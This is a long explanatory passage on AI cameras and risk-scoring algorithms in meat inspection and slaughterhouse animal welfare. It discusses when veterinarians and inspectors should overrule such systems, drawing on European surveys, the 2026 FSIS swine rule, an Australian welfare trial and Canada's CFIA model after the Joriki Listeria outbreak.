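Sometimes everyone can see the lesion but they disagree about whether it is bad enough to make the meat unfit. More accurate detection cannot resolve that disagreement, because p, the probability that the meat is unfit, depends on a standard for what counts as unfit.

*When to condemn?* (Majewski, Alban and Sandberg, 2025) describes an attempt to find such a standard for broilers. The researchers showed official veterinarians in 11 European countries pictures of carcasses with increasingly severe lesions and asked whether the meat was fit for consumption. The pictures covered only conditions on the outside of the bird, such as emaciation, skin lesions, arthritis and injuries. The wider project covers 13 codes that the researchers want every country to use.

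By June 2026, 155 official veterinarians had contributed to the survey, according to Alban and colleagues. The researchers defined a benchmark threshold for each lesion, using 66.7% (plus or minus 1%) as the criterion for consensus. About 103 of the 155 veterinarians would therefore condemn a bird right at the threshold, and 52 would not.

Agreement among two thirds of veterinarians is a reasonable threshold if the aim is to treat farmers alike. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the survey measured what veterinarians would do, not whether people who ate the meat would fall ill. The veterinarians also judged from pictures and could not handle the bird. Even if a system applied this standard perfectly, a third of veterinarians would want to overrule it on a borderline carcass.

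A veterinarian may judge the same carcass differently the second time. In *Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses*, two official veterinarians inspected pigs on site and judged video recordings of the inspections three to six months later. The researchers compared each veterinarian's two sets of decisions on 22 codes, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and for how rare a finding is. Agreement was almost perfect for every code except condemnation of the whole carcass. The switch to video may explain part of the difference, but it had little effect on agreement for the other codes.

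Referring a carcass only because its severity is close to the threshold achieves little, because the reviewer is least accurate there and the case for referral under the formula is weakest. Applying a consistent threshold is probably fairer, with the authority reviewing it from time to time. The veterinarian should overrule the system when something else about the carcass calls for a different decision.

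### One abscess or a sick animal

The most common reason to examine a carcass further is that a lesion may be part of a disease that has spread through the body. The plant can usually trim the affected part and keep the rest if the disease is local, but the veterinarian condemns the whole carcass if it has spread.

Vieira-Pinto, Langkabel and colleagues (2022), in *A European survey on post-mortem inspection of finishing pigs*, asked 44 official veterinarians in 26 countries how they make this distinction. For each of ten findings, the veterinarians answered whether they condemn the carcass in all cases or only when the disease is generalised. These are five of the ten:

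| Finding | Condemn in all cases | Only if generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting (cachexia) | 33 | 8 |
| Jaundice | 27 | 16 |
| Erysipelas, a bacterial infection | 24 | 19 |
| Abscesses | 1 | 40 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 38 |

Across all ten findings, 73% of the answers were "only if generalised", but the veterinarians disagreed about what "generalised" meant. The researchers offered a definition based on congested organs, pinpoint bleeding in several organs, or several reactive lymph nodes. In about half of these answers the veterinarian used that definition alone, in 21% they added other signs, and in 29% they used only their own criteria. The survey had only one to three respondents per country, so it cannot establish what is normal in any one country, but the disagreement shows that a developer could not simply look up the right answer.

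A veterinarian who finds an abscess in a pig has to consider where it is, how old it is and what else is wrong with the animal. A single abscess normally means trimming, but one in the spleen, brain or heart is more serious, because bacteria can hardly reach those organs except through the blood. Abscesses in the lungs together with a bitten tail suggest that an infection entered at the tail and spread. A fresh abscess with a thin wall makes it likely that bacteria are in the bloodstream, while an old one may be left over from an infection the pig survived.

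A camera that photographs only the lungs cannot judge whether the meat is safe, however accurately it finds abscesses. The software should refer the case to the veterinarian with the findings from every inspection station, including those on the tail. The veterinarian should be free to pass a carcass the software would condemn, or condemn one it would pass, because a small lesion can make a carcass unfit to eat and a large one can be harmless after trimming.

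### Diseases missing from the training images

Software trained on a fixed list of findings has no category for a new disease. It may assign the lesion to the most similar category or, more dangerously, give the carcass a low score that looks the same as a clean result. In either case, p reflects only the findings on the list and does not estimate the risk from the new disease.

In June 2026, FSIS (2026) told small plants about a confirmed Texas case of New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots feed on the living flesh of animals. It asked people to look for draining or enlarging wounds and for larvae around body openings. A camera trained to recognise faeces and machine oil might miss such a wound, or flag it as dirt for an operator to trim off. A person who had read the bulletin could start looking for these signs immediately.

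Staff must be able to stop an animal or carcass for a reason that is not on the software's list, without first proving what is wrong with it. Developers can also program a system to refer images to a person when they differ greatly from its training set. That helps with strange-looking lesions but not with a new disease that looks like a familiar one.

### When the records disagree with the camera

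According to Vieira-Pinto and colleagues, European law lists 20 grounds for declaring a finishing pig's meat unfit, and only five refer to changes that post-mortem inspection can detect. Most of the grounds could therefore still apply when a camera finds nothing wrong.

The farm a carcass came from can matter more than how the carcass looks. *Risk-based inspection as a cost-effective strategy to reduce human exposure to cysticerci* modelled inspection for beef tapeworm larvae in British cattle. It estimated that 2,354 of 2.5 million carcasses a year were infected and that inspectors missed 85% of them. In slaughter data from 2015, 34% of infected animals had been on a high-risk farm, compared with 11% of uninfected ones.

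On these figures, the average animal has about a 0.09% chance of infection. A history on a high-risk farm multiplies the odds by 0.34 / 0.11, or about three, and raises the chance to 0.29%. Inspection misses so many infections that a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.25%, which is still more than twice that of an average uninspected animal.

An earlier test can outweigh a clean-looking carcass even more decisively. In *Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination*, researchers used data on 382,789 cattle slaughtered in Northern Ireland in 2015 to estimate that the skin test for bovine tuberculosis detects 89% of infected cattle and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 uninfected ones, while post-mortem examination detects only 54% of infected cattle. If 1% of cattle were infected (an invented figure), an animal that failed the skin test but looked clean after slaughter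 would still have about a 98% chance of having tuberculosis.

Evidence from the camera and the records should be combined, with each source weighted by its accuracy, because a simple vote between them can give the wrong answer. A carcass should go to the veterinarian if ante-mortem inspection labelled the animal "suspect" or a test came back positive, whatever the camera finds. A clean image should never cancel a referral made for another reason.

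Smell, touch and laboratory results can also justify overruling the system. An abnormal odour can make meat unfit, but a photograph can't record it, so an inspector who smells one has evidence the system lacks. A laboratory finding of illegal drug residues is enough to reject a carcass that looks perfect. But a negative test for one hazard is not a reason to pass a carcass with visible disease.

### The 2026 American rule on looking instead of cutting

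The FSIS visual inspection rule, issued on 21 May 2026, made it optional for American inspectors to touch pig carcasses during inspection. Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026) reports that inspectors may still cut lymph nodes and feel organs when they need to identify a defect.

FSIS argued that inspectors condemn few pigs and can detect the relevant diseases from other visible changes. Seven years earlier, FSIS (2019) had been more cautious and kept the cutting and feeling, which can reveal infections such as *Mycobacterium avium*, because it wanted more information about the effect on public health. It planned to collect that information from plants with waivers, but in its 2025 proposal it decided that its condemnation records were sufficient and the waivers unnecessary.

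The records support part of the argument. Inspectors condemned only about 6 pigs in 10,000 when cutting and feeling were routine, so cutting cannot have led to more condemnations than that. But a comparison using the waivers would have shown directly which lesions inspectors miss when they only look.

*Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs* reports an Italian trial in which visual-only inspection found lesions in 52% of animals, against 42% for traditional inspection. The line ran at 380 pigs an hour, so cutting left inspectors less time to look at the rest of the carcass. However, the veterinarians doing traditional inspections had not been trained to classify lesions before the trial, which probably explains some of the gap. Feeling the liver seemed to help detect hepatitis, although that difference was not statistically significant.

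Inspectors' discretion to examine a carcass more closely is the right safeguard, but they need a reason to use it and enough time. If a lesion is deep in a lymph node and has no outward sign, an inspector has no reason to cut into the node, and a camera will not detect the lesion either. A camera could usefully prompt an inspector to feel an organ that looks slightly abnormal, as long as inspectors do not skip this check just because the camera has not prompted them.

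Inspectors may find it harder to get enough time. The Pig Site's *USDA finalizes swine inspection changes expected to cut industry costs* (2026) puts the industry's savings at $7.4–14.7 million a year. At the pay figures in PolicyRisk's summary, that matches the wages of three to five plant sorters on each of 31 lines. For plants under traditional inspection, the rule also makes the set number of federal inspectors per station a maximum, and FSIS estimates that 14 of these plants could manage with one or two fewer inspectors at each of the head and viscera stations. At one pig every 3.3 seconds, an inspector cannot stop to cut a lymph node without retaining the carcass or slowing the line. The separate proposal on line speeds would make clear that an inspector may slow production whenever, FSIS wrote, "in their judgement" the plant has lost control of its process. In June 2026 FSIS was still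 reviewing comments on that proposal.

### When the camera fails

A dirty lens or a broken lamp can make a bad carcass look clean, so the plant has to know whether a clear result is based on adequate images. If one of the four camera towers around the Danish line stops working, the other three still produce images, but a clear result no longer covers the whole carcass. The software should then refer every carcass until somebody repairs the tower.

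The number of flags can also reveal a possible camera fault. In the example with 200 contaminated carcasses in 10,000, the camera raises 269 flags, or about 12 an hour on a line that handles 428 carcasses an hour. By chance alone, an hour without any flags would occur roughly once in 100,000 hours, so a supervisor who sees such an hour should suspect the camera before crediting the slaughter team with cleaner work. A sudden increase in flags may also be due to a camera fault, or to a machine upstream that has started tearing intestines.

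Referring every carcass to a person works as a fallback only if the plant has enough people to inspect them. A ten-minute camera failure on that line would leave 71 carcasses for people to check. If the plant has reduced its staff because the camera normally helps, it must slow or stop the line until the camera works again. Bittsánszky and colleagues include a defined return to manual procedures among their conditions for using AI in food safety. They also want plants to run an updated model alongside the old one or manual checks until somebody has verified it. In *Trust, but verify*, Muriki, a food safety manager, argues that AI should be treated like any other critical control point (a step in a HACCP plan where control is essential) if it does the same job.

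### Stop freely, but give reasons to clear

Under one proposal, a person may stop any product without explanation but must give a reason for clearing one that the system has flagged. Clearing requires more justification because a held carcass can be released later, while a wrongly cleared one may reach consumers. The rule also lets inspectors act on a strange smell or a wound that nobody has seen before, even if they cannot yet explain it.

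However, the proposal should distinguish between holding a carcass and condemning it, because condemnation soon becomes final. Anyone on the line should be able to hold a carcass freely, but the veterinarian should record a reason for condemning one, just as for clearing one the system has flagged.

Giving reasons also takes time. The Danish camera flagged 7.5% of the carcasses on which inspectors had recorded no faeces. At 428 carcasses an hour, that would be about 32 an hour, or one every two minutes, which is too often for anyone to write a paragraph each time. Tapping an option such as "clean skin", "machine oil" or "already trimmed" is realistic, and the Danish Technological Institute has already given operators of its cattle system a touchscreen for marking false alarms and missed contamination. Those marks can help developers find recurring faults, provided that they check a sample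 and do not assume that a hurried operator is always right.

Even a single tap makes agreeing with the system slightly easier than disagreeing with it. This could strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the system flags faeces, the result would be some unnecessary trimming, which is a minor loss. When it recommends condemnation, the result would be the destruction of sound carcasses, so agreeing and disagreeing should take the same effort.

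A person should need a better reason to overrule a more reliable flag. In the 10,000-carcass example, a flag from the camera alone is right 23% of the time, so an operator who clears three out of four is probably doing the job well, and "clean skin" is a good enough reason to clear one. When the camera and the inspector have independently flagged the same carcass, they are right 91% of the time, and anyone who wants to clear it should have a second person look first.

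## When should a person overrule the system on how animals are treated?

Letting anyone stop a carcass without giving a reason makes sense for live animals too, but if an animal may be conscious after stunning, a worker should stun it again before examining it. Most other welfare questions, such as whether a worker hit a pig or only steered it, can wait until somebody has watched the video.

### What a camera measures and what people infer

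In *Technologies for automatic assessment of pig welfare using animal-based indicators*, Ramon-Perez, Camerlink and colleagues found 16 systems built to monitor pig welfare in slaughterhouses. Five are used in the lairage (the pens where animals wait) to count pigs, measure noise or free space, or monitor handling. Five more monitor stunning and bleeding, and six check carcasses and organs for lesions.

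All of these systems record physical events or signs, such as a pig falling, a worker using an electric goad, a carcass dropping from the line, a current flowing for a certain number of seconds, or a wound on a tail. No sensor directly records pain, fear, consciousness or a handler's intentions. People infer these from the physical signs, and those inferences can be wrong even when the measurement is perfect.

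Tail wounds are relatively easy to measure. PigInspector, a German camera system, detected 77.8% of tail lesions with a specificity of 99.7%, and 72% of the tails it flagged had a lesion. But the wound does not show who was responsible. Ramon-Perez and colleagues suggest that older lesions probably began on the farm and fresh ones on the lorry or in the lairage. A veterinarian can accept the camera's count but reject the plant's explanation for the lesions.

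Fear is harder to measure. STREMODO, a German sound monitor, detects pigs' distress calls, and in a 2004 test its results correlated strongly (0.78–0.87) with the judgement of six experts who heard the same recordings. It picks up sound from a whole group, so it cannot show which pig screamed or why. It can also miss a frightened pig that freezes and makes no sound.

Human records of animal treatment are often no better than the system's. *Opportunities for Regulatory Authorities to Assess Animal-Based Measures at the Slaughterhouse* (Voogt, Schrijver and colleagues, 2023) reports that official veterinarians in the Netherlands have instructions that mention falls, slips, vocalisations and signs of consciousness. The law does not require them to record these for pigs and cattle, and they do not routinely do so. If a camera counts 40 falls in a day, an official who doubts the number may have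 no human count to compare it with and has to watch the video.

### Signs that an animal is still conscious

*Welfare of pigs at slaughter*, an EFSA opinion, recommends that staff check for consciousness between stunning and hoisting, during sticking (the cutting of the main blood vessels), and during bleeding. EFSA's opinions *Welfare of sheep and goats at slaughter* and *Welfare of cattle at slaughter* use the same three stages. The table combines signs from these opinions with others from *Indicators used in livestock to assess unconsciousness after stunning* (Verhoeven, Gerritzen and colleagues, 2014) and *Impact of Procedures and Human-Animal Interactions during Transport and Slaughter*, a review of research on pigs.

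| Sign after stunning | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The animal does not collapse, or tries to get up or lift its head | It is conscious |
| Rhythmic breathing | It is conscious or coming round |
| Spontaneous blinking, or eyes that follow movement | It is conscious |
| Vocalising | It is conscious |
| Blinking when something touches the eye | Ambiguous just after electrical stunning, when the reflex can persist; a warning sign during bleeding |
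| No seizure after electrical stunning | The stun may have failed |
| Kicking | Normal during the seizure that follows electrical stunning; after carbon dioxide, regular kicking suggests that the animal is coming round |

The same movement can mean opposite things after different stunning methods. Slaughterhouses usually stun cattle with a captive bolt gun, which drives a metal rod into the skull. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that after this kind of stunning, spinal reflexes are a poor guide to whether the brain is still working.

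A lack of movement does not show that a pig is unconscious either. *Agonic Aspiration of Blood*, a study of electrically stunned pigs, cites earlier findings that 80% of badly stunned pigs breathed rhythmically but only 5% tried to get up. This may be because a weak current can immobilise a pig without making it unconscious. A camera that detected only large movements would miss most of these pigs, as would a worker who assumed that a limp pig was unconscious.

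Spontaneous blinking is strong evidence of consciousness. However, *The Feasibility of Animal-Based Indicators of Consciousness and Unconsciousness for Stunning*, a review on sheep, cites research in which experts thought that observers might not get close enough to see it.

Three commercial systems check every pig after stunning. The French CET' Automatique blows air at the eye and films whether the pig blinks. A system from the Austrian company Genba Solutions looks for mouth opening and body movements after carbon dioxide stunning, and the Dutch company Argus sells one called Signs of life. Ramon-Perez and colleagues found no external validation of any of them. An EU project called aWISH is now testing welfare sensors in working slaughterhouses. It had 22 installations by October 2025, according to CORDIS's progress report *Animal Welfare Indicators at the SlaughterHouse*, which gives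 no accuracy figures.

### Stun first, review later

Suppose 1% of the 3,000 pigs a plant kills in a day are still conscious after stunning, and a sensor detects them with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity (all invented figures). The sensor would correctly flag 27 conscious pigs, miss three, and raise about 149 false alerts. If a person reviewed the video before acting on each alert, the plant could avoid most of the 149 unnecessary second stuns, but the 27 conscious pigs would be bleeding during the review. The referral formula would therefore count the animal's suffering during a review as a harm of reviewing.

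*Welfare of pigs at slaughter* recommends an immediate back-up stun when a pig shows signs of consciousness. The worker should do the same when a sign is ambiguous, because resolving the doubt would take at least as long as stunning the animal. The worker should also be free to stun any animal that the system has judged unconscious, without asking anyone. Nobody should dismiss an alert because the pig looks limp. The worker should stun it again first, and can then decide whether the alert was false.

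The second stun interrupts the worker, who has to reach an animal that may be kicking, and 149 false alerts a day would tempt staff to ignore them. The plant should improve the sensor or add a second indicator, such as breathing. Until then, a fixed rule is safer than asking a hurried worker to guess which alerts are real.

After a second stun, nobody can test whether the animal was conscious beforehand, so the system should save the video leading up to it. The animal welfare officer can then look for patterns, such as several second stuns in a row that suggest a worn electrode or a tired operator.

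### An Australian plant that added clickers to its cameras

*Multispecies Animal Welfare Monitoring* (2026) is the final report on a trial at an Australian plant that slaughters calves, sheep, lambs and goats. The company Impetus Animal Welfare prepared it for the Australian Meat Processor Corporation (AMPC), an industry body. The plant had cameras from the unloading ramp to the bleeding rail, and the software also received data from the electrical stunner.

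The AI was originally meant to detect welfare problems by itself. But the four kinds of animal differed in size and movement, they hid one another from the cameras, and the lighting varied. Detection was too unreliable in some areas, so staff began logging events with handheld clickers, including dropped carcasses, deaths and handling problems. The clickers were meant to make up for the software's weaknesses, but their records also gave the plant its first usable baseline and a standard for checking the AI. The animal welfare officer reviewed footage for signs of consciousness and poor handling.

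By the end of the trial, the system could count animals, detect dropped carcasses and log when someone took the captive bolt gun from its place. It could not interpret every kind of behaviour, and AMPC concludes that such systems cannot reliably judge intent or subtle behavioural cues in crowded scenes.

The report gives a success rate of 96.6% for 21,622 electrical stuns on eight days in October 2025. Daily rates ranged from 93.2% to 98.1%, and rates also differed between operators. A stun counted as successful unless it had a "duration failure", which happened 729 times. The stunner also logged 270 "induction failures", which the calculation does not subtract separately. If none of these overlapped with the duration failures, subtracting them too would lower the success rate to 95.4%.

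Either way, the figure measures the electricity delivered, not its effect on the animal. If the electrodes are in the wrong place, too little current may pass through the brain, however long it flows. An animal can also wake up if the worker takes too long to cut its blood vessels. AMPC acknowledges that current and duration "do not independently confirm stun effectiveness". A short stun may still have worked, so 729 is not a count of conscious animals. But a short stun is a good reason to stun again, and the machine detects it immediately.

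Welfare at the plant did seem to improve. Risk assessments called for 23 interventions in the first two months, 7 in the next four and 3 in the last six, and the problems became less severe. The plant also regained its full animal welfare certification.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to AI. The plant also slowed the line, modified the restraint that holds animals for stunning, improved unloading and trained its staff. It changed owners, and handled fewer animals during the transition. It had no reliable digital records from before the trial. Regulators were already watching it closely, so it would have had to improve with or without cameras. The biggest drop, from 23 interventions to 7, came when the AI was only partly in place. AMPC says that many of the largest gains followed operational changes, and does not credit the AI alone.

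The assessments are another weakness. They are described as independent in the text but labelled "Impetus risk assessments" in the results table, which means the company behind the report also rated the plant's progress. Impetus led an earlier trial at a beef plant too, described in AMPC's *Animal husbandry AI objective measurement validation in Australian processing plants* (2025). Its warnings against spending too much on automation are reassuring, but someone with no role in the project should have done the scoring.

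### Do slaughterhouse cameras reduce violations?

England has required cameras wherever live animals are present in slaughterhouses since November 2018, and every plant had complied by early 2019. The environment department's review of the law, *The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* (Defra, 2023), reports that serious welfare breaches fell by 30% between 2019/20 and 2020/21. However, the 2019/20 total included 98 breaches connected with the introduction of the camera rules and related requirements. Without those, the fall was 11%.

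Even 11% is weak evidence of deterrence, because plants already had cameras in both years. The second year also coincided with the pandemic, which changed how officials inspected, so a fall in recorded breaches could mean that workers behaved better or that officials noticed less. Elsewhere in the same review, Defra says the pandemic figures were not significantly different from the year before and takes this as a sign that monitoring still worked. It cannot easily use the same figures to show that cameras changed behaviour.

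The evidence that cameras help officials prove violations is stronger. In 2020/21, officials identified at least 10% of breaches through live or recorded video. They suspended or revoked 39 certificates of competence, and used video in 13 of those cases. Video also supported some workers whose performance was in doubt. However, the Food Standards Agency told Defra of numerous cases in which footage it had requested was lost.

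People consulted for Defra's review disagreed about whether cameras deter abuse, and some thought the effect wore off. Only ten organisations replied in writing. The campaign group Animal Justice Project, in *Industry wide review whitewashes abattoir abuse*, rejected Defra's favourable conclusion and pointed to its own investigations. Such investigations can show that abuse continues in plants with cameras, but not how common it is. Cameras probably deter some abuse, but Defra's figures cannot show how much.

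### Choosing which clips to watch

Inspection teams in England must watch at least 15 minutes of footage each working day. At a plant with one camera running for ten hours, that would be 2.5% of the footage, and the share is smaller at real plants because they have many cameras. An algorithm that caught only half of all incidents would find 20 times as many as a random 2.5% sample, if somebody watched every clip it selected.

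The consultancy Deloitte developed AI4Animals with the meat company Vion and two Dutch welfare organisations, Dierenbescherming and Eyes on Animals. The software detects people, animals and objects in slaughterhouse video, tracks how they move and interact, and selects clips that may show a problem. The animal welfare officer or a manager then watches the clips and decides what to do, according to Eyes on Animals' *Positive Development in Better Monitoring Animal Handling in Slaughterhouses* (2021).

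More recent results come mainly from the companies. *Reinventing camera surveillance in slaughterhouses* (Schumacher, 2025), presented at a conference in June 2025, describes a case from one of Deloitte's clients. The client used the system to analyse crowding at one slaughterhouse and concluded that the main causes were uncoordinated unloading by lorry drivers and the use of paddles to move the animals. It changed the unloading procedure and phased out the paddles, after which bottlenecks fell significantly. At the same conference, Klont (2025) showed that Vion was using AI4Animals at unloading and in the lairage and had added a function that counts pigs as they leave the lorry.

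Schumacher also quoted a professor, Rodenburg, who called the system "a valid solution for smart monitoring". But the presentation did not include the system's sensitivity or specificity, or the number of bottlenecks before and after the change. The case is good evidence that managers can use the system to fix a recurring problem, but it doesn't show how many incidents the system misses.

Reviewers should be free to dismiss a clip, because a worker turning a pig with a paddle can look much like one striking it. They have time to watch the clip twice, listen to the worker and ask a colleague. Nobody should be punished because of an alert alone, especially since constant monitoring itself raises concerns for workers. But the reviewer works for the plant and may prefer not to find a violation. Reviewers should therefore have to give a short reason for dismissing a clip, and the official veterinarian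 should be able to see the dismissed clips.

The plant should also keep reviewing a random sample of footage, because the software may not recognise a form of mistreatment that nobody has labelled. Random review is inefficient, but it can catch any kind of mistreatment.

### What a veterinarian loses on a screen

Veterinarians can also inspect live animals remotely by video. *Remote antemortem inspection at slaughter in Sweden* (Hansson, Medin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, without AI, that tested how much this changes what they find. Two students close to finishing their veterinary degrees inspected the same animals at the same time. One stood by the pens with a smartphone mounted on the back of the hand, while the other watched the live video and could ask for a closer look. They recorded their findings separately and swapped roles between sessions.

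At a large slaughterhouse, the students inspected 4,032 pigs. They agreed on 99.4% of them and disagreed on about 24. Because most pigs had nothing wrong with them, the students would have agreed on more than 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The results were worse at a small slaughterhouse, the kind of remote site where video inspection would save the most travel. The students saw 39 cattle and 10 sheep there, and the on-site and remote findings differed significantly. The problems they recorded were long hooves, lameness and dirty coats, which take more judgement to assess. The sample was too small to show whether the video or the students' different standards caused the disagreement.

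The excellent result for pigs is weak evidence about sick animals, because most of the findings were tail injuries, the only category that the students examined in the first nine sessions. They rejected only one animal as sick, a sow that they had not flagged during unloading and noticed later in a pen. Neither student was an experienced official veterinarian, so both could have been wrong even when they agreed.

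The remote inspector could not touch or smell an animal, or follow it with their own eyes as it moved away. Poor video sometimes left less time for each animal. A fixed camera would miss even more, because nobody would be there to walk round the pen or move closer. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* notes that dirt and humidity can also blur the picture.

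Video has one advantage over a visit. Defra points out that sheep may hide lameness when a person is present, and a camera can record how they walk when no one is there. A veterinarian who sees a limp on video should not dismiss it just because the sheep walks well during the inspection. Remote inspection seems reasonable for routine checks on pigs, if a trained person on site can film them and a veterinarian can come when something looks wrong. Hansson and colleagues also consider it essential that veterinarians can visit when necessary.

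### Who should act, and how fast

Someone with the skill and equipment to stun an animal again must be present whenever the plant is slaughtering animals. People also need to be there to help an animal that has fallen and cannot get up, examine one that looks sick, and stop a worker who is beating one. In each case the animal needs physical help or protection, so alerting someone in a distant office is not enough.

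Questions about patterns can wait hours or days, such as how often a team uses goads, whether one operator has more short stuns than the others, where pigs fall and which farms send animals with bitten tails. Reviewers can compare the video with other records and overrule the system if its explanation does not fit the evidence. But they should deal with a dangerous floor or a faulty stunner without waiting for the pattern to become clear.

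The system should make some stops without human consent, because a delay would harm the next animal and the measurement is simple. If the carbon dioxide concentration is too low, the equipment should not admit another group of pigs. If the line stops, no more animals should enter the restraint. The Australian plant installed an automatic cutoff that alerted the stunner operator when the chain stopped, and fewer animals then piled up on the table. A pig that shows no blood flow after sticking should not reach the scalding tank until somebody has checked it. VisStick, a Danish camera system, alerts an operator when it detects no blood, and its provider reports a detection rate of 98–100% in internal tests.

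An automatic stop could make matters worse if it halted the whole line, because animals that were already unconscious might wake up before a worker had cut their blood vessels. The system should hold back animals that have not yet been stunned, while staff continue to bleed those that have. A worker must be able to override the stop if it traps an animal in the restraint or prevents staff from bleeding a stunned one. Restarting should also be a person's decision, once they have fixed the fault and checked every animal between the stunner and the scalding tank.

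## What happens when an algorithm decides which plants are inspected?

Inspectors can overrule a camera only at plants they are sent to. Agencies with more plants than inspectors often use a risk-targeting model, which scores each plant to help officials decide where to send inspectors and how often.

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) uses an algorithm called the Establishment-based Risk Assessment model to decide which plants to inspect. It covers food plants of every kind, including meat and poultry plants since July 2022. Reviewers examined the model closely after a fatal outbreak in 2024 involving a factory that made plant-based drinks, but it scores meat plants with the same formula.

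### From product to score

The Canadian model is a scoring algorithm. People chose its formula and weights, and a model of this kind need not involve machine learning. CFIA's *Audit of Establishment-based Risk Assessment Model* (2025) sets out the calculation, which starts with the harm that foodborne illness does to Canadians each year. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equivalent to one lost year of full health. For each of 18 pathogens, the model attributes part of the harm to each product, such as cheese made with pasteurised milk, and divides that part among the plants that make the product according to their volume. It then adjusts the result for the plant's own safety measures and record:

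score = adjustment × sum of (harm from pathogen × share due to product × plant's share of the product's supply)

In a hypothetical example, a pathogen causes a loss of 1,000 DALYs a year among Canadians, 2% of that harm comes from one kind of cheese, and a plant makes 5% of the cheese. The plant's starting score is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1. If good safety measures and a clean record give it an adjustment of 0.4, its final score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

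The safety measures include a full-time quality assurance employee, a plan for microbiological sampling, and audits by private firms. The record covers inspection results, enforcement, recalls and confirmed food safety complaints. To set the weights, CFIA asked 29 experts to judge the relative risk of 173 criteria and used the median of their answers.

The score puts the plant in one of seven categories, with category 1 the riskiest. Officials also consider other information, such as what inspectors have heard, when they plan the year's visits, so the score alone does not determine how many inspections a plant gets. The Globe and Mail's *The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's reliance on third-party audits is a risk*, published in December 2024, reported that about 80% of the country's roughly 8,000 federally licensed plants were in the two lowest-risk categories. Many of these were due a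 "less detailed" inspection once a year, but some did not receive one.

The auditors invented a dairy plant and had CFIA staff run it through the model with different data:

| Fictional dairy plant | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million kg a year, satisfactory inspections | 0.3843 | 5 |
| Same plant, one zero missing from its volume | 0.0384 | 6 |
| Same plant, one zero too many | 3.8429 | 4 |
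| One confirmed microbiological complaint | 0.4129 | 5 |
| Five such complaints and a Class 1 recall | 2.5589 | 4 |
| Two sanitation violations | 3.1010 | 4 |

Volume matters so much because the score estimates harm to the whole population. A small plant with terrible hygiene can score lower than a large one with good hygiene. This makes sense for an agency trying to prevent as much illness as possible, but each of the small plant's customers may face a higher risk. Plants report their own volume, and a typing error in that figure can change the score more than two sanitation violations do.

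### The Joriki outbreak

Joriki Inc. packaged Silk and Great Value plant-based drinks at a plant in Pickering, Ontario. In 2021, CFIA assessed the plant as not high-risk, based on factors such as the type of food and the manufacturing process. The agency therefore did not carry out a licence inspection, according to its *Statement on the conclusion of the food safety investigation* (2024).

Consumers had complained about possible allergens, off-tastes and mould in the plant's products in 2018, 2019 and 2023–24. CFIA says it visited the plant in response and that Joriki made the necessary corrections. The Globe and Mail reported that no CFIA inspector had visited in the five years before the outbreak, which is hard to reconcile with CFIA's account. Either way, nobody from the agency had checked the plant's protections against *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can kill, according to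 *Federal food-safety regulator launches inspection blitz after deadly listeria outbreak* (Robertson and Blaze Baum, 2025).

Genome sequencing later traced illnesses from the outbreak strain back to August 2023. CFIA learned of the outbreak and of a positive coconut milk sample on 20 June 2024. A laboratory matched the sample to the outbreak strain on 26 June, and inspectors went to the plant that day. The recall came on 8 July, and the affected lines shut down the same day. Twenty people fell ill, 15 of them went to hospital, and three died.

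The Canadian Press' *FOI documents suggest plant-milk facility was 'haven for listeria,' experts say*, from April 2026, reports that inspectors found the plant's hazard plan did not list *Listeria* and the plant did not test its finished products for it. They also found condensation on the ceiling and peeling paint on the floor in the pasteurisation areas. Joriki had told The Globe and Mail that it swabbed the production line and tested finished products, and that CFIA had never raised concerns before the outbreak. Investigators never confirmed the original source. Pasteurisation kills *Listeria*, so the bacteria may have entered the drinks afterwards.

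### What the model did and what the plant did

Joriki was responsible for making safe drinks, and if CFIA's findings are right, it neglected basic precautions. The low ranking did not cause those failures, but it reduced the chance of a visit that could have exposed them. An inspector who read the hazard plan would have had a good chance of noticing that it omitted *Listeria*, even without taking swabs. Lawrence Goodridge, a food safety professor at the University of Guelph, told The Canadian Press that the outbreak could have been prevented. That is plausible, but nobody can be sure without knowing how the contamination began or what the plan contained in earlier years.

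It is also unclear how far the current model was responsible for the 2021 ranking. According to the audit, CFIA added manufactured foods, the group that includes plant-based drinks, to the model only in April 2023. CFIA may have used an earlier version or a separate assessment in 2021. When the first known illnesses occurred, though, the model had covered this group for about four months, and the plant still had not had a licence inspection.

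A formula that starts with past illness is likely to underestimate the risk from a new kind of product. No one had linked plant-based drinks to illness in Canada before, and a three-year CFIA survey completed in 2022 had found no *Listeria* in its samples. Proulx (2025), in *Focus on Food Safety*, argues that the drinks deserved a high ranking anyway, because they have a nearly neutral pH, are rich in nutrients for bacteria and contain no antimicrobial additives. This is convincing, since anyone could have known those properties in 2021 without any record of illness.

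### What the reviewers found

Twelve of the model's 16 risk factors come from a questionnaire that each plant fills in about itself. Plants did not have to complete it during the period the auditors examined, April 2023 to December 2024. Completion rates ranged from 65% to 94% depending on the type of food, and a plant that gave no answers received the average category for its type. A plant with worse safety measures than its competitors could therefore get a better category by leaving the questionnaire blank.

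CFIA asked inspectors to review a plant's answers before its first planned inspection of this kind. Inspectors could not correct the answers themselves and could only advise the plant to do so. The auditors looked at 58 inspections of plants with completed questionnaires and found no record that an inspector had reviewed the answers. The database had no specific field for recording a review, so some inspectors may have done one without writing it down.

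Most complaints and recalls never reached the model either. Of the complaint files the auditors tested, 76.0% did not reach it because the databases had no common field to link them to a plant, and 15.6% because of data entry errors. For recalls, the figures were 77.5% and 13.2%. If no file was counted under both causes, more than 90% of each type were missing.

Better databases might not have changed Joriki's score, however. The model counts only confirmed food safety complaints, and CFIA had judged the complaints about Joriki to be isolated incidents that posed no food safety risk. In the dairy example, even a confirmed microbiological complaint raised the score by only 7% and left the category unchanged.

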